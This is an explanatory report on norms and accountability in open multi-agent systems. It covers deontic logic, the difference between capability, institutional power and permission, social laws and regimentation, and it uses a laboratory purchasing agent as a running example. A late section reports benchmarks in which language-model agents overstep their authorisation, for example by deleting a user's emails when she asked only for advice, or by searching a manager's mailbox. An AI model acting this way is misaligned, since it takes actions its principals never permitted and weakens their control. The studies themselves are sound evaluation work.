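# What agents can do and what they ought to do: norms and accountability in open multi-agent systems

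## What are open multi-agent systems and norms?

An open multi-agent system is made up of interacting agents that have different owners and goals, unknown inner workings and behaviour that nobody can predict. Online marketplaces, auctions and procedures for settling disputes become such systems when software takes part on behalf of people or firms. Much of the research on these systems concerns norms, which are standards for what an agent must, may or must not do. An agent may be able to break them. This research draws on law and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

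### Agents, principals and openness

In this literature, an agent is software that pursues a goal with some independence, choosing its own steps. A multi-agent system is any system in which several agents interact. Most agents of practical interest act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues compare the principal to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing. The owner remains subject to the government's rules and bears the consequences of a bad filing, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. Similarly, the rules of a marketplace apply to the people and firms behind the agents.

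Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, call a multi-agent system open if it has three characteristics:

1. The internal architectures of the members are not public knowledge.
2. The members do not necessarily share a notion of global utility, that is, a common measure of how good an outcome is for the system as a whole.
3. Nobody can predict the members' behaviour and interactions in advance.

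When an agent's architecture is unknown, an observer has to infer its beliefs and intentions from its behaviour. Artikis and colleagues therefore write their rules entirely in terms of observable behaviour. For example, a rule can require an agent to send a payment by Friday, but requiring it to intend to pay would be useless because no one could check. Agents also have divergent goals, so one may break a rule because it benefits from doing so, as well as by accident. Their interactions are unpredictable, so designers have to expect outcomes they did not plan for.

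The definition of an open system by Artikis and colleagues does not require that members can come and go as they please, although people often use the term that way. Ten firms that let their agents trade only with one another could still form an open system, provided that no firm can inspect another's agent and each wants a better price. Noriega and colleagues list free entry and exit among the features of agents that make norms useful, along with possible malice or incompetence and some liability for what the agents do. They add that the activity should recur, since a one-off encounter needs no regulation, and that the participants must be able to perceive the acts that the rules cover.

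### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The standard illustration is the library regulations at Imperial College in London. *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (Jones and Sergot, 1995) uses them as its main example, and *Reasoning About Obligations* (van der Torre, 1997) lists four of the rules. Borrowers must complete a separate form for each volume. They should return books by the due date. They must not exceed their allowance, which is 6 books for undergraduates, 10 for postgraduates and 20 for academic staff. The library will issue no book to a borrower who has books overdue.

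These few lines contain all the basic kinds of norm. Returning a book on time is an obligation. Holding a seventh book is, for an undergraduate, a prohibition. Holding a sixth is a permission, which the undergraduate can use or leave unused. Deontic logic writes the three as O, F and P and defines two of them from the first. If φ stands for some statement, such as "the borrower returns the book", then:

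- Fφ means O(not φ): to forbid something is to oblige people not to do it.
- Pφ means not O(not φ): something is permissible when there is no obligation to refrain from it.

Permission in this sense is separate from both capability and institutional power. Capability is what an agent is physically or technically able to do. Institutional power is the standing to change someone's rights or duties by an act that the institution's rules recognise.

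The best-known system, standard deontic logic, explains O through ideal states, as Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum describe in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*. Oφ is true in the present state if φ is true in all of its perfect alternatives, the states in which everything is as it should be. The logic assumes that at least one perfect alternative exists, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The present state need not be one of them, so "she ought to return the book" can be true even if she does not return it.

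### The ideal and the actual

Jones and Sergot see this gap between what ought to be and what is as the reason to use deontic logic. They imagine a chief librarian who wants a more efficient library and asks some engineers for a computer version of the regulations. In van der Torre's retelling, the request has two readings. The librarian may want a program that advises people on their rights and obligations in the library as it stands. Or the librarian may want the engineers to treat the regulations as a specification and automate the issue and return of books so that the library behaves as the rules require. In the second case, the engineers might try to make what happens match what ought to happen through regimentation, which means designing the system so that a forbidden act is impossible or has no effect. But much of what the rules cover happens outside the building, and a program at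 the issue desk cannot fetch a book from a borrower's flat.

Meyer and colleagues make the same distinction for databases. A person's age never decreases, so a personnel record in which it does is wrong, and the software should reject it. A firm may also hold that salaries should never decrease. If it then cuts someone's pay, the record of the cut is correct, and a database that rejected it would misrepresent the firm. Meyer and colleagues call the salary rule a soft constraint, meaning that the system must be able to store a violation and mark it as one. In their library example, a borrower must return a book within three weeks. If the borrower doesn't, the system registers a violation, which creates a new obligation to pay a $2 fine.

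The fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when someone has broken another obligation. The library's refusal to lend to people with overdue books is similar, since it applies only after a borrower has missed a due date. Imperial College London's current regulations still set loan allowances and due dates, though some items now renew automatically, and provide for fines when a reader is late returning a book that someone else has requested.

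Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated, are easy to understand but surprisingly hard to formalise. Meyer and colleagues give four statements about a computer system: there should be no error; if there is no error, there should be no warning; if there is an error, there should be a warning; there is an error. These would seem consistent to an engineer, but on a natural translation into standard deontic logic they contradict one another. All the ideal states are free of errors and therefore of warnings, so the absence of a warning is obligatory. But an error has occurred, so a warning is obligatory too. Meyer and colleagues respond with richer logics that treat what ought to be the case separately from what someone ought to do. The example suggests that a working specification has to cover what should happen after something has gone wrong, as well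 as describe perfect behaviour.

Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, doubts that rules for computers need words like "ought". A firewall, the filter between a network and the internet, runs on instructions such as "drop everything that comes from this address", with no "ought" in them. Most of the Babylonian code of Hammurabi has the same form: whoever steals an animal belonging to a god or the court shall pay thirtyfold. Logrippo adds that in computing, calling a behaviour forbidden usually just means that it will not take place. That is fair for a firewall, whose owner controls every packet that passes through it. The Babylonian example supports his case less well, because a penalty for theft is useful only where people are able to steal. In this respect, a marketplace full of other people's agents is more like Babylon than like a firewall.

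### From legal texts to trading agents

Research on norms for software agents grew partly out of attempts to put legislation into a computer. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of rules from which a machine can draw conclusions. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, by Barker, Jones and colleagues, describes how the research developed from there. In the 1990s Sergot and the philosopher Andrew Jones turned to deontic logic, first as a way to represent law. Sergot came to think that computer scientists should also learn from law, and could adopt its ways of governing a society. In a 1993 passage quoted by Logrippo, Jones and Sergot had already proposed that law, computer systems and many other organisations are all normative systems, meaning sets of interacting agents, human or artificial, whose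 conduct is governed by norms. Sergot's work with Artikis and Pitt on open systems followed. Other groups built "electronic institutions", computational environments that use roles, protocols and rules to structure how agents interact.

For a long time this research had few applications, as Noriega and colleagues conceded. Language models have changed that. A model with a goal, some tools and access to other systems can search, book, bargain and pay over many steps. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that people who build these agents are meeting problems of coordination and accountability that multi-agent researchers have studied for decades, although they admit that their own field has failed to make its results known. Their example of a travel-booking agent closely fits the third mark of openness. A user asks for flights to a conference and gets a pair that matches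 the programme. The next time, the same request may produce a return flight on the morning of the last day because that ticket was on sale.

By late 2026 agents of this kind were handling real money. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. In an experiment called Project Deal, the AI company Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent, run on its Claude models, to buy and sell goods for them in an internal market. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in during the bargaining. Agents with a stronger model closed about two more deals on average than agents with a weaker one, and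 the people they represented did not always notice the difference in results. The market was only partly open, because although the agents had different principals with opposed interests, one company had made all the models and also ran the market. Trade between firms has no such common owner, and protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent already let agents from different companies exchange information and coordinate tasks.

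Payment firms are preparing for such trade. In June 2026 Visa announced a link between its network and OpenAI's ChatGPT that lets agents pay suppliers. The user sets spending limits, supplier restrictions and approval rules, as Exame's *Seu próximo cliente não vai marcar reunião* (2026) reports, and Visa handles fraud detection, disputes and refunds. A month later Visa reported that agents had made real purchases in Europe, in a programme with more than 30 card issuers. According to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua's *Сможет ли искусственный интеллект заменить платежные сервисы*, the main question about such purchases is who authorised the spending. Another is how the user can check what the agent did and contest a mistake. Card rules treat an agent's purchase like any other online sale, so the seller carries most of the risk in a dispute and needs records of what the parties offered, accepted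 and delivered.

A spending limit covers only a small part of what two traders expect of each other. Van der Torre describes a minimal trade procedure in which the seller makes an offer, the buyer accepts, the seller delivers and the buyer pays. He objects that a diagram of those four steps records only the ideal course. It cannot represent late goods or an unpaid bill, or distinguish a violation from a legitimate exception, such as a regular customer who has credit and need not pay on delivery.

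### The claim and a test case

This report examines a claim that Dignum and Dignum make for research on norms and institutions, that specifications should set out what agents ought to do as well as what they can do. Such specifications are supposed to make agents in open systems predictable and accountable, so that one party can require another to explain its conduct, judge the explanation and impose consequences.

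A small purchase will serve to test it. B is the purchasing agent of a laboratory, and S is the agent of a supplier. They deal with each other in an online marketplace that belongs to neither principal. Three limits apply to B:

- B's payment credential works for amounts up to $10,000.
- The marketplace treats B's orders as binding up to $5,000.
- The laboratory permits B to place orders up to $2,000.

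B orders 100 sensors from S for $1,500. S must deliver the sensors by day 10 or refund $150. B must pay within five days of delivery.

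## How does what an agent can do differ from what it ought to do?

B's three limits come from different places. The payment credential fixes how much B is able to spend, the rules of the marketplace fix which of its orders are binding, and the laboratory's instructions fix which orders it may place. Artikis and colleagues separate such matters by specifying an open system on four levels:

1. Physical capability: what an agent can do in practice.
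2. Institutional power: which of its acts have an effect under the institution's rules.
3. Permission, prohibition and obligation: what it may, must not and must do.
4. Sanctions and enforcement policies: what follows when an agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory.

The distinction between capability, power and permission was already standard in the study of law. Artikis and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules for each, in a form a computer can execute.

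### Institutional power and "counts as"

In an auction room, raising a hand counts as making a bid. At a formal meeting, banging the table with a mallet counts as closing the meeting if the chairperson does it. Somebody in the audience can bang the mallet too, but that doesn't close the meeting. Artikis and colleagues take their account of such cases from Jones and Sergot, who in 1996 described institutional power as a special case of a more general relation, in which an institution's rules make doing A count as doing B. An agent has the power to do B if its doing A counts as doing B in that institution.

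In everyday language, "she made a bid" can mean either that she raised her hand or that the price went up. Artikis and colleagues therefore call an act valid if the agent had the power to perform it at that moment, and invalid, or void, if it did not. A void bid is still an event, but it does not change the price. In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt relate this to the distinction between brute and institutional facts. Who is holding a painting is a brute fact that anyone can see, while who owns it is an institutional fact that depends on which earlier acts were valid.

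A valid act may still be forbidden. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use David Makinson's example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a mixed-religion couple unless both promise to bring up their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, but the church may reprimand him. Jones and Sergot added that the priest might be too ill to perform the ceremony. He would then still have the power to marry people but lack the capability.

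Artikis and Sergot build mismatches between power and permission into a specification of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information online. In one version, a merchant has the power to send a quote to any consumer, but has permission only if the consumer asked for one or the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. An eleventh unsolicited quote is forbidden but valid. The consumer can accept it and create a contract, and the merchant faces a penalty. In another version, merchants have the power to quote only to consumers who have asked. Unsolicited quotes are then void, so consumers cannot accept them. The first ten to each consumer are still permitted, so the merchant can use them as advertisements without penalty.

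The choice between these versions affects who bears the risk of a forbidden act. If the act is valid, the other party can rely on it and the institution deals with the wrongdoer separately, but if it is void, the other party has to check that it was permitted before relying on it. The couple in Makinson's example may know nothing of the priest's instructions, which is a good reason not to make the validity of their marriage depend on those instructions.

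### Four orders and an unpaid bill

The same reasoning applies to B. Suppose the marketplace checks B's credential before accepting an order, so B cannot submit an order that the credential does not cover. Four orders of different sizes then have four different outcomes.

| Order | Can B submit it? | Is it binding? | May B place it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary purchase |
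| $3,000 | Yes | Yes | No | The laboratory has a contract with S, and B has broken its instructions |
| $7,000 | Yes | No | No | There is no contract, but B has still broken its instructions |
| $12,000 | No | No | No | The credential check stops the order |

Labelling each order "authorised" or "unauthorised" would hide most of this. The orders for $3,000 and $7,000 breach the same instruction from the laboratory, but they are very different for S, which can safely ship goods against the first and has no contract under the second. S can look up the marketplace's limit but probably cannot see the laboratory's.

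"Forbidden" in the table means forbidden by the laboratory. The marketplace's rules do not prohibit an order for $3,000. Artikis and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that each society has a single institution, whose rules determine both power and permission. But an agent trading for a principal will often have to follow at least two sets of rules.

Spending limits also can't ensure that B pays what it owes, only that it doesn't pay too much. If S delivers the sensors on day 8, B must pay by day 13. B's credential covers the $1,500 and the laboratory permits the payment, but B can still fail to send it.

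### The contract-net specification

Artikis and colleagues demonstrate the four levels on the contract-net protocol, a method of allocating tasks that dates from the late 1970s. In their version, a cartographer wants data on where oil lies in a region, and explorers sell it. The cartographer calls for proposals and the explorers bid. The cartographer can then award the task to one bidder, reject all the bids or issue a new call. The winner must report its result, and the cartographer must then pay. Each step has a deadline.

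Capability is simple here, because any agent can send any message at any time. What matters is which messages count. In plain words, the rule for bidding is that an explorer has the power to bid if:

- the cartographer has sent it a valid call for proposals in this round;
- the bid is for the task in the call or a related one;
- the deadline for bids has not passed; and
- the explorer has not already made a valid bid in this round.

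An agent has a power only if a rule grants it. The specification represents permission separately, although in this example Artikis and colleagues make it coincide with power. Obligation also has its own rules. Once the cartographer has validly awarded a task and a waiting period has passed, the winning explorer must report its result before a further deadline. If the obligation is still outstanding at that deadline, the specification records a sanction against the explorer. Recording the sanction does not impose a penalty, so a designer would have to add one.

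Artikis and colleagues run the specification with one cartographer and three explorers, e1, e2 and e3:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cartographer calls for proposals | All three explorers gain the power to bid |
| 2 | e2 bids | e2 loses the power to bid again in this round |
| 3 | The bidding deadline passes | e1 and e3 lose the power to bid |
| 4 | e1 bids | The bid is void and changes nobody's powers |
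| 5–7 | The cartographer issues a new call, e2 bids and the deadline passes | The cartographer can award the task to e2 or reject the bid |
| 8 | The cartographer awards the task to e2 | The cartographer has no powers left for now |
| 9 | The waiting period ends | e2 has both the power and the obligation to report |
| 10 | The reporting deadline passes with no report | The obligation ends and e2 has a sanction on record |

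Explorer e1's late bid was void, and it was also forbidden because permission follows power in this example. It brought no sanction because the specification sanctions only unmet obligations.

Keeping the levels apart also lets software check how they relate. With n explorers and at most r rounds, the longest possible run has (2n + 1)r + n + 5 steps. Each round has up to n calls, n bids and a deadline. One award and n − 1 rejections follow, and then the report, the payment and three more deadlines. With three explorers and two rounds, that makes 22 steps, and a search of that length found no state in which an agent had a power that it was forbidden to use. The rules guaranteed this result by equating permission with power, but the same search applied to B's rules would find the $3,000 order. Another query looked for states in which the cartographer may reject a bid but need not. A call, a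 bid and the deadline are enough to reach one. Rejection becomes obligatory only after the cartographer has awarded the task to someone else.

Sanctions often work by changing what an agent can do. In NetBill, a fine reduces a merchant's bank balance and therefore how much it can pay. A merchant that has sent one consumer 100 unsolicited quotes is suspended, meaning it loses the power to issue quotes. Other designs block forbidden acts or make them void, so no sanction is needed.

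### Does "ought" imply "can"?

It seems unreasonable to demand the impossible, and philosophers express this as the principle that "ought" implies "can". The principle has several versions because "can" has several meanings. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) compares them in a logic of agents who "see to it that" something happens. The weakest version requires only that an obligation be logically possible to meet. Standard deontic logic guarantees this by assuming at least one alternative in which every obligation is met. A stronger version requires ability, meaning that the agent has a choice available now that would guarantee the result. Other versions also require opportunity, a situation in which the agent can exercise that ability.

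Requiring only that an agent be able to fulfil its obligations allows some odd ones. An agent could have a duty to ensure that it either rains or does not rain, and would fulfil it whatever it did. Philosophers therefore often add that the agent must control the result, or that it must be able to violate the duty. Under the second requirement, B has no genuine duty to refrain from placing a $12,000 order, because it cannot place one.

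In NetBill, the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not hold when "can" means being able to send a payment. A consumer is able to send a payment only if its available funds cover the amount. Its obligation to pay starts when it validly accepts a quote and ends when it pays or the deadline passes, regardless of its funds. So a consumer with $60 available that accepts a quote for $100 is obliged to make a payment that it is unable to send, and it faces sanctions when the deadline passes.

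Writing the rule this way prevents an agent from escaping an obligation by making itself unable to meet it. Suppose S delivers the sensors on day 8, and on day 9 B spends the rest of the laboratory's budget on something else. If obligations lasted only as long as the ability to meet them, B would have cancelled its debt by spending the money. One way to keep part of the principle is to require ability only when the agent takes on the obligation. B could pay when it ordered the sensors, so its later inability does not release it. The cause of the inability would then matter in deciding how to respond to the failure. A bank outage lasting the whole payment period would be a better excuse than having spent the money elsewhere.

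Artikis and Sergot also address the problem earlier, by forbidding a consumer to accept a quote it cannot afford. The acceptance is still valid, so the merchant has its contract. But the consumer has broken a rule it could have followed by declining, so it can be penalized for that without being punished for failing to do the impossible. Applying the rule requires somebody to verify the consumer's funds. Artikis and Sergot suggest that the consumer could certify its balance to whatever computes the permissions, without revealing it to the other traders.

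Moses, Tennenholtz and Shoham, whose work on "artificial social systems" Artikis and Pitt review, build a version of the principle into their laws. For each agent i and state w, Able<sub>i</sub>(w) is the set of actions that the agent is physically capable of performing, and Legal<sub>i</sub>(w) is the set that the laws allow. The laws must satisfy three conditions:

- Legal<sub>i</sub>(w) ⊆ Able<sub>i</sub>(w): every allowed action is physically possible.
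- Legal<sub>i</sub>(w) ≠ ∅: at least one action is always allowed.
- Each agent knows which actions the laws allow it to perform.

An agent in such a system can always perform at least one lawful action. If only one remains, the agent in effect has to perform it, and is able to. In NetBill, which has no such guarantee, a consumer may have permission to accept a quote but be unable to because of a broken connection.

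When an obligation requires an act with institutional effect, "can" must also include power. Explorer e2 can meet its obligation only by making a valid report, so it needs the power to report for as long as the obligation lasts. Designers of sanctions therefore risk removing a power that an agent needs to meet an obligation. If the marketplace suspended S and thereby removed its power to issue refunds, S could no longer validly refund B the $150 it owed for a late delivery.

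### Normative ability

Norms also affect what an agent can achieve by restricting what other agents do. In *On obligations and normative ability*, Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005) use "normative ability" to mean what an agent can achieve while everyone keeps the norms. This can differ from what the agent can guarantee however the others behave. For example, B cannot guarantee getting either 100 sensors or $150, because S might ignore the order and refuse a refund. But if everyone keeps the norms, B can secure one or the other by placing the order.

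In other ways, B's normative ability is narrower than its capability, because B must also keep the norms. It can buy $3,000 worth of equipment, and the marketplace will treat the order as binding, but the purchase would exceed the laboratory's limit. Norms therefore make some results possible for an agent and rule out others.

Artificial social systems use a closely related idea, the legal plan, which chooses an allowed action in every state. For each goal the designers consider socially acceptable, an agent must have a legal plan that achieves it as long as all other agents obey the laws. Designers can use this requirement to judge a set of laws. Too few laws may let agents get in one another's way, as robots on a shared grid would if each could move anywhere, while too many may leave an agent with no legal plan. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore looked for minimal laws, which forbid as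 little as possible while still ensuring that agents behave as the specification requires.

Artikis and Pitt object that members of an open system do not always obey, and that social laws of this kind cover only permissions. These laws contain no obligations to pay or deliver, and no powers to make a contract. Because others may disobey, B's normative ability does not guarantee that it will get the sensors. But it is still useful to compare that ability with what B can guarantee by itself, because the difference is what B is relying on others to do.

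### Capability and authority in language-model agents

NetBill's designers wrote its permissions as rules. A language-model agent typically receives tools, credentials and an instruction in ordinary language, and has to infer much of what it may do from the instruction. Access to a payment function doesn't by itself give the agent permission to use it, though it is easy to assume that it does.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that capability and authority vary independently. A model that reasons well may have no authority to act, and a weak model may have broad credentials. Tests that compare an agent's tool call with a reference answer cannot show whether the agent had authority, because a correct call may still be unauthorised. In their critical review of research up to August 2026, they found better evidence that agents' means of acting had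 expanded than that agents' actions were properly authorised. This is a judgement about the representative systems they examined, not a measurement of the whole field.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends asking whose authority an agent is exercising and for what task, as well as which credential it is using. For example, if B bought supplies for two laboratories with the same card, the card would not show which laboratory had approved an order.

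*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capability from both its assigned role and its operational authority. Capability depends on the model, its tools, its credentials and its environment. The role is the job the agent has been given, often in a prompt. Operational authority is what the agent may currently do, within a ceiling set by its principal. An agent told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a valid order for a broker, because its prompt influences what it is likely to do but does not set an enforceable limit.

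Shajari also distinguishes an agent's standing authority from the approval of a particular request. A trading agent may have authority to place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order might still have to wait for a compliance check. Authority can also change while the agent stays the same. In one of Shajari's examples, an approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. Because the approval predates the change, the enforcement point rejects the order and the agent must seek new approval.

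The evidence for this design comes from scripted tests of a trading prototype with a simulated broker. In those tests, the software kept the distinctions and rejected out-of-date orders. This shows that the design can be implemented, but not how often agents would overstep in real markets or whether the method would work in other fields. Whether an order that got past the controls would bind the principal is a separate question of institutional power.

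Terminology can obscure these differences. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures "authority" by finding which outcomes the participants in a system can bring about, alone or together, which is close to what Artikis and colleagues call capability. Chen and colleagues found that the named permission modes and workflow roles of coding agents did not reliably indicate this authority. A planning mode, for instance, might disable one method of editing files while leaving another available. Artikis and Pitt noticed a similar ambiguity in older computer models of organisations, where "empowerment" sometimes meant institutional power and sometimes permission.

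Two benchmarks from late 2026 test whether agents stay within their permissions when they could exceed them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent does so, but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for advice. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping and variations on them. They deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible, on the principle that being able to delete files is not permission to delete them. Each task could be completed without overstepping.

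In tests by Zhang and colleagues, four models, run in several configurations, went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the unauthorised action would cause direct harm, so a test for harm alone would have missed many cases. The tasks derive from known failures and put the agents under some pressure, so these figures are not estimates for everyday use. They may also omit some overstepping, because the researchers counted only actions they had specified in advance.

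*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details when the contact record it already had was enough. The six models that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of the tasks.

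Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. But three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so they had few weak agents to compare. Cao and colleagues included models that did too little to overstep much. Among their six strongest models, overstepping varied considerably even though completion rates were nearly the same. Both studies are consistent with the view that an agent needs some competence to overstep, and that further competence does not make it keep to its limits.

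Overstepping was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without it in 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed. They describe the benchmark as a stress test because an automated check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had overstepped. When people reviewed a random sample of 20 tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

Agents can also ask their principals what they may do. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after adjustment for the model, its software, its reasoning effort and the type of task. However, asking may not have caused the difference, since careful agents may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The simulated user was also always available and never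 changed its mind. Asking can also change what an agent is permitted to do, which further reasoning cannot. If B asks the laboratory about the $3,000 order and the laboratory agrees, the order becomes permitted, even though B's credential and the marketplace's rules stay the same.

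## What does building a norm in as a constraint achieve?

The laboratory could stop relying on B's judgement by lowering the limit on B's payment credential to $2,000. B could not then submit the $3,000 order, whatever it had concluded about its instructions. A norm built in as a constraint needs no penalties, and everyone else can plan on the assumption that nobody will break it. Researchers first worked out these advantages in detail for robots that share a space.

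### Social laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford, each with its own programmer. A single programmer could write the code for all of them, but would have to revise it whenever somebody added a robot. The robots could instead settle each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller, but they might have to do so at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose agreeing beforehand on rules, which they call social laws. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, no two robots collide head-on. Each programmer gives up some options and in return knows something about how the other robots will behave.

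They test the idea on a grid of n rows and n columns, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and two robots on the same square have collided. The robots receive destinations at random times. If the robots cannot sense one another, one law that works makes them all follow the same snaking loop through every square without stopping. They never collide, but a robot may have to travel round the whole grid to reach a neighbouring square, so a trip can take on the order of n² steps.

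A better law is possible if each robot can detect others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, with the direction alternating from one street to the next. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first, and more detailed rules govern movement inside the blocks. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents collisions and that, if the robots are few compared with the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid can be completed in about t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes at most about three times as long. Each robot still chooses its destinations and the order in which it visits them.

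In their general model, a social law lists actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. The designers choose a set of "focal states" that agents may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with.

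Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Designers do this only once, before the system starts, so a long computation is acceptable, but the difficulty still limits the size of system they can handle. Shoham and Tennenholtz identify some easier cases. In one, each agent consists of separate components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. In another, there are few moves from each state and a fixed number of focal states, with short plans between them that always pass through the same states. If designers drop any one of the conditions on focal states and plans, the problem is NP-complete again.

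All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge this and leave open how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents.

### Norms as deleted moves

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, represent a system K as a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is a possible move, labelled with the agent that can make it. A norm η is a set of forbidden arrows. Deleting these arrows from K gives K † η, the system as it would be if every agent complied. The norm is effective if the designer's objective φ is true in K † η. Every state must keep at least one outgoing arrow, so that there is always a lawful next step.

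B's purchase of the sensors, leaving out the refund, gives an example with four states:

- **Ordered.** S can deliver the sensors, which leads to Delivered, or let day 10 pass, which leads to Broken.
- **Delivered.** B can pay, which leads to Settled, or let the payment deadline pass, which leads to Broken.
- **Settled.** The deal is complete and nothing further changes.
- **Broken.** One party has let the other down and nothing further changes.

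The norm forbids the two moves into Broken. With those moves available, three histories are possible: S fails to deliver, S delivers but B fails to pay, or S delivers and B pays. Deleting the two moves leaves only the third history, so every order ends in Settled.

Larger systems need software to check what a constraint achieves. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* discusses two trains that run in opposite directions on circular tracks and share a narrow tunnel. Each train can be in the tunnel, waiting to enter it or away from it, which gives nine joint states. The norm forbids either train to stop in the tunnel, and allows the eastbound train to enter only from the waiting position and only when the westbound train is away. Once the transitions that violate the norm are deleted, no sequence of moves puts both trains in the tunnel together.

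Bench-Capon recommends deletion as a convenient way to test a norm on the assumption that everyone complies with it. The test is valuable because a norm that fails it would not achieve its objective even if everyone obeyed it, so better enforcement would not help. Passing the test does not show that the norm will work in practice, because removing an arrow from the diagram does not stop S from missing the deadline.

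### How many agents must comply?

Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also examine partial compliance by deleting only the forbidden arrows that belong to the agents who comply. If S complies and B does not, the arrow from Delivered to Broken remains and the deal can still fail. The deal can also fail if B complies and S does not, so the norm on the sensor purchase works only if both comply.

The main example has four agents at a conference that share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC at the same time, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The agents take turns. Under the norm, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again.

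Both a and b must comply, because either could keep the printer forever and leave the other without it. Their compliance is not enough, since c and d could hold on to the two scanners and b would never get one. If c or d complies as well, one scanner keeps circulating and the objective holds.

Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a norm as the largest number k such that the objective still holds whenever any k or fewer agents disobey. Here the resilience is 0, because the objective would fail if a or b alone disobeyed, though not if d alone did. If a leaves the conference, the objective still holds when any one of the other three disobeys, so the resilience is 1. If all four agents stay but each needs only a PC, it is 2, because two agents that hoard PCs still leave one for the others to share. The norm is worded the same way in each case, but its resilience depends on how scarce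 the resources are and who needs them.

How hard it is to check whether a group's compliance is enough depends on the objective. If something must happen in every possible history, a designer only has to check the case where that group alone complies, because further compliance only removes histories. But if something should remain possible, further compliance may make it impossible, so the designer also has to check every larger group that contains it. In general this problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in which a computer can quickly check a counterexample.

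A marketplace that runs some of the agents itself could use this analysis to find out whether their obedience would be enough for the norm to work. The analysis shows how much disobedience a norm can withstand, but it doesn't predict how much will occur.

### Regimentation in running systems

*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, addresses how to get the agents in a system to comply with its norms. Designers can choose between regimentation and enforcement. Artikis and colleagues explain that an automated auction that regiments bidding can either refuse to transmit a forbidden bid or treat it as void.

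Electronic institutions build such controls into the infrastructure through which agents communicate. The designers divide an activity into "scenes", such as registration and bidding, and specify which messages each role may send in each scene. Each agent communicates through a governor, software that passes on only the messages allowed at that point. Bench-Capon compares this to a menu with some options greyed out. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) observes that agents cannot violate norms in ISLANDER, a tool for designing electronic institutions, or in S-MOISE+, which organises agents into roles and groups.

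Minsky and Ungureanu's "law-governed interaction", which Artikis and colleagues summarise, sets out four principles for coordinating an open system:

1. The system must enforce its policies.
2. Enforcement must be decentralised, so that one failure cannot stop everything.
3. Designers must state each policy explicitly, instead of leaving it implicit in the agents' code.
4. A policy should impose no cost on agents that are not subject to it.

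Both designs suit open systems, since the controls act on an agent's messages and require no knowledge of how it works inside.

Law-governed interaction also covers obligations. If an agent does not fulfil an "enforced obligation", a dedicated device enforces it. For B's purchase, such a device might send S the $1,500 on day 13 if B had not already paid. It would need access to the laboratory's money.

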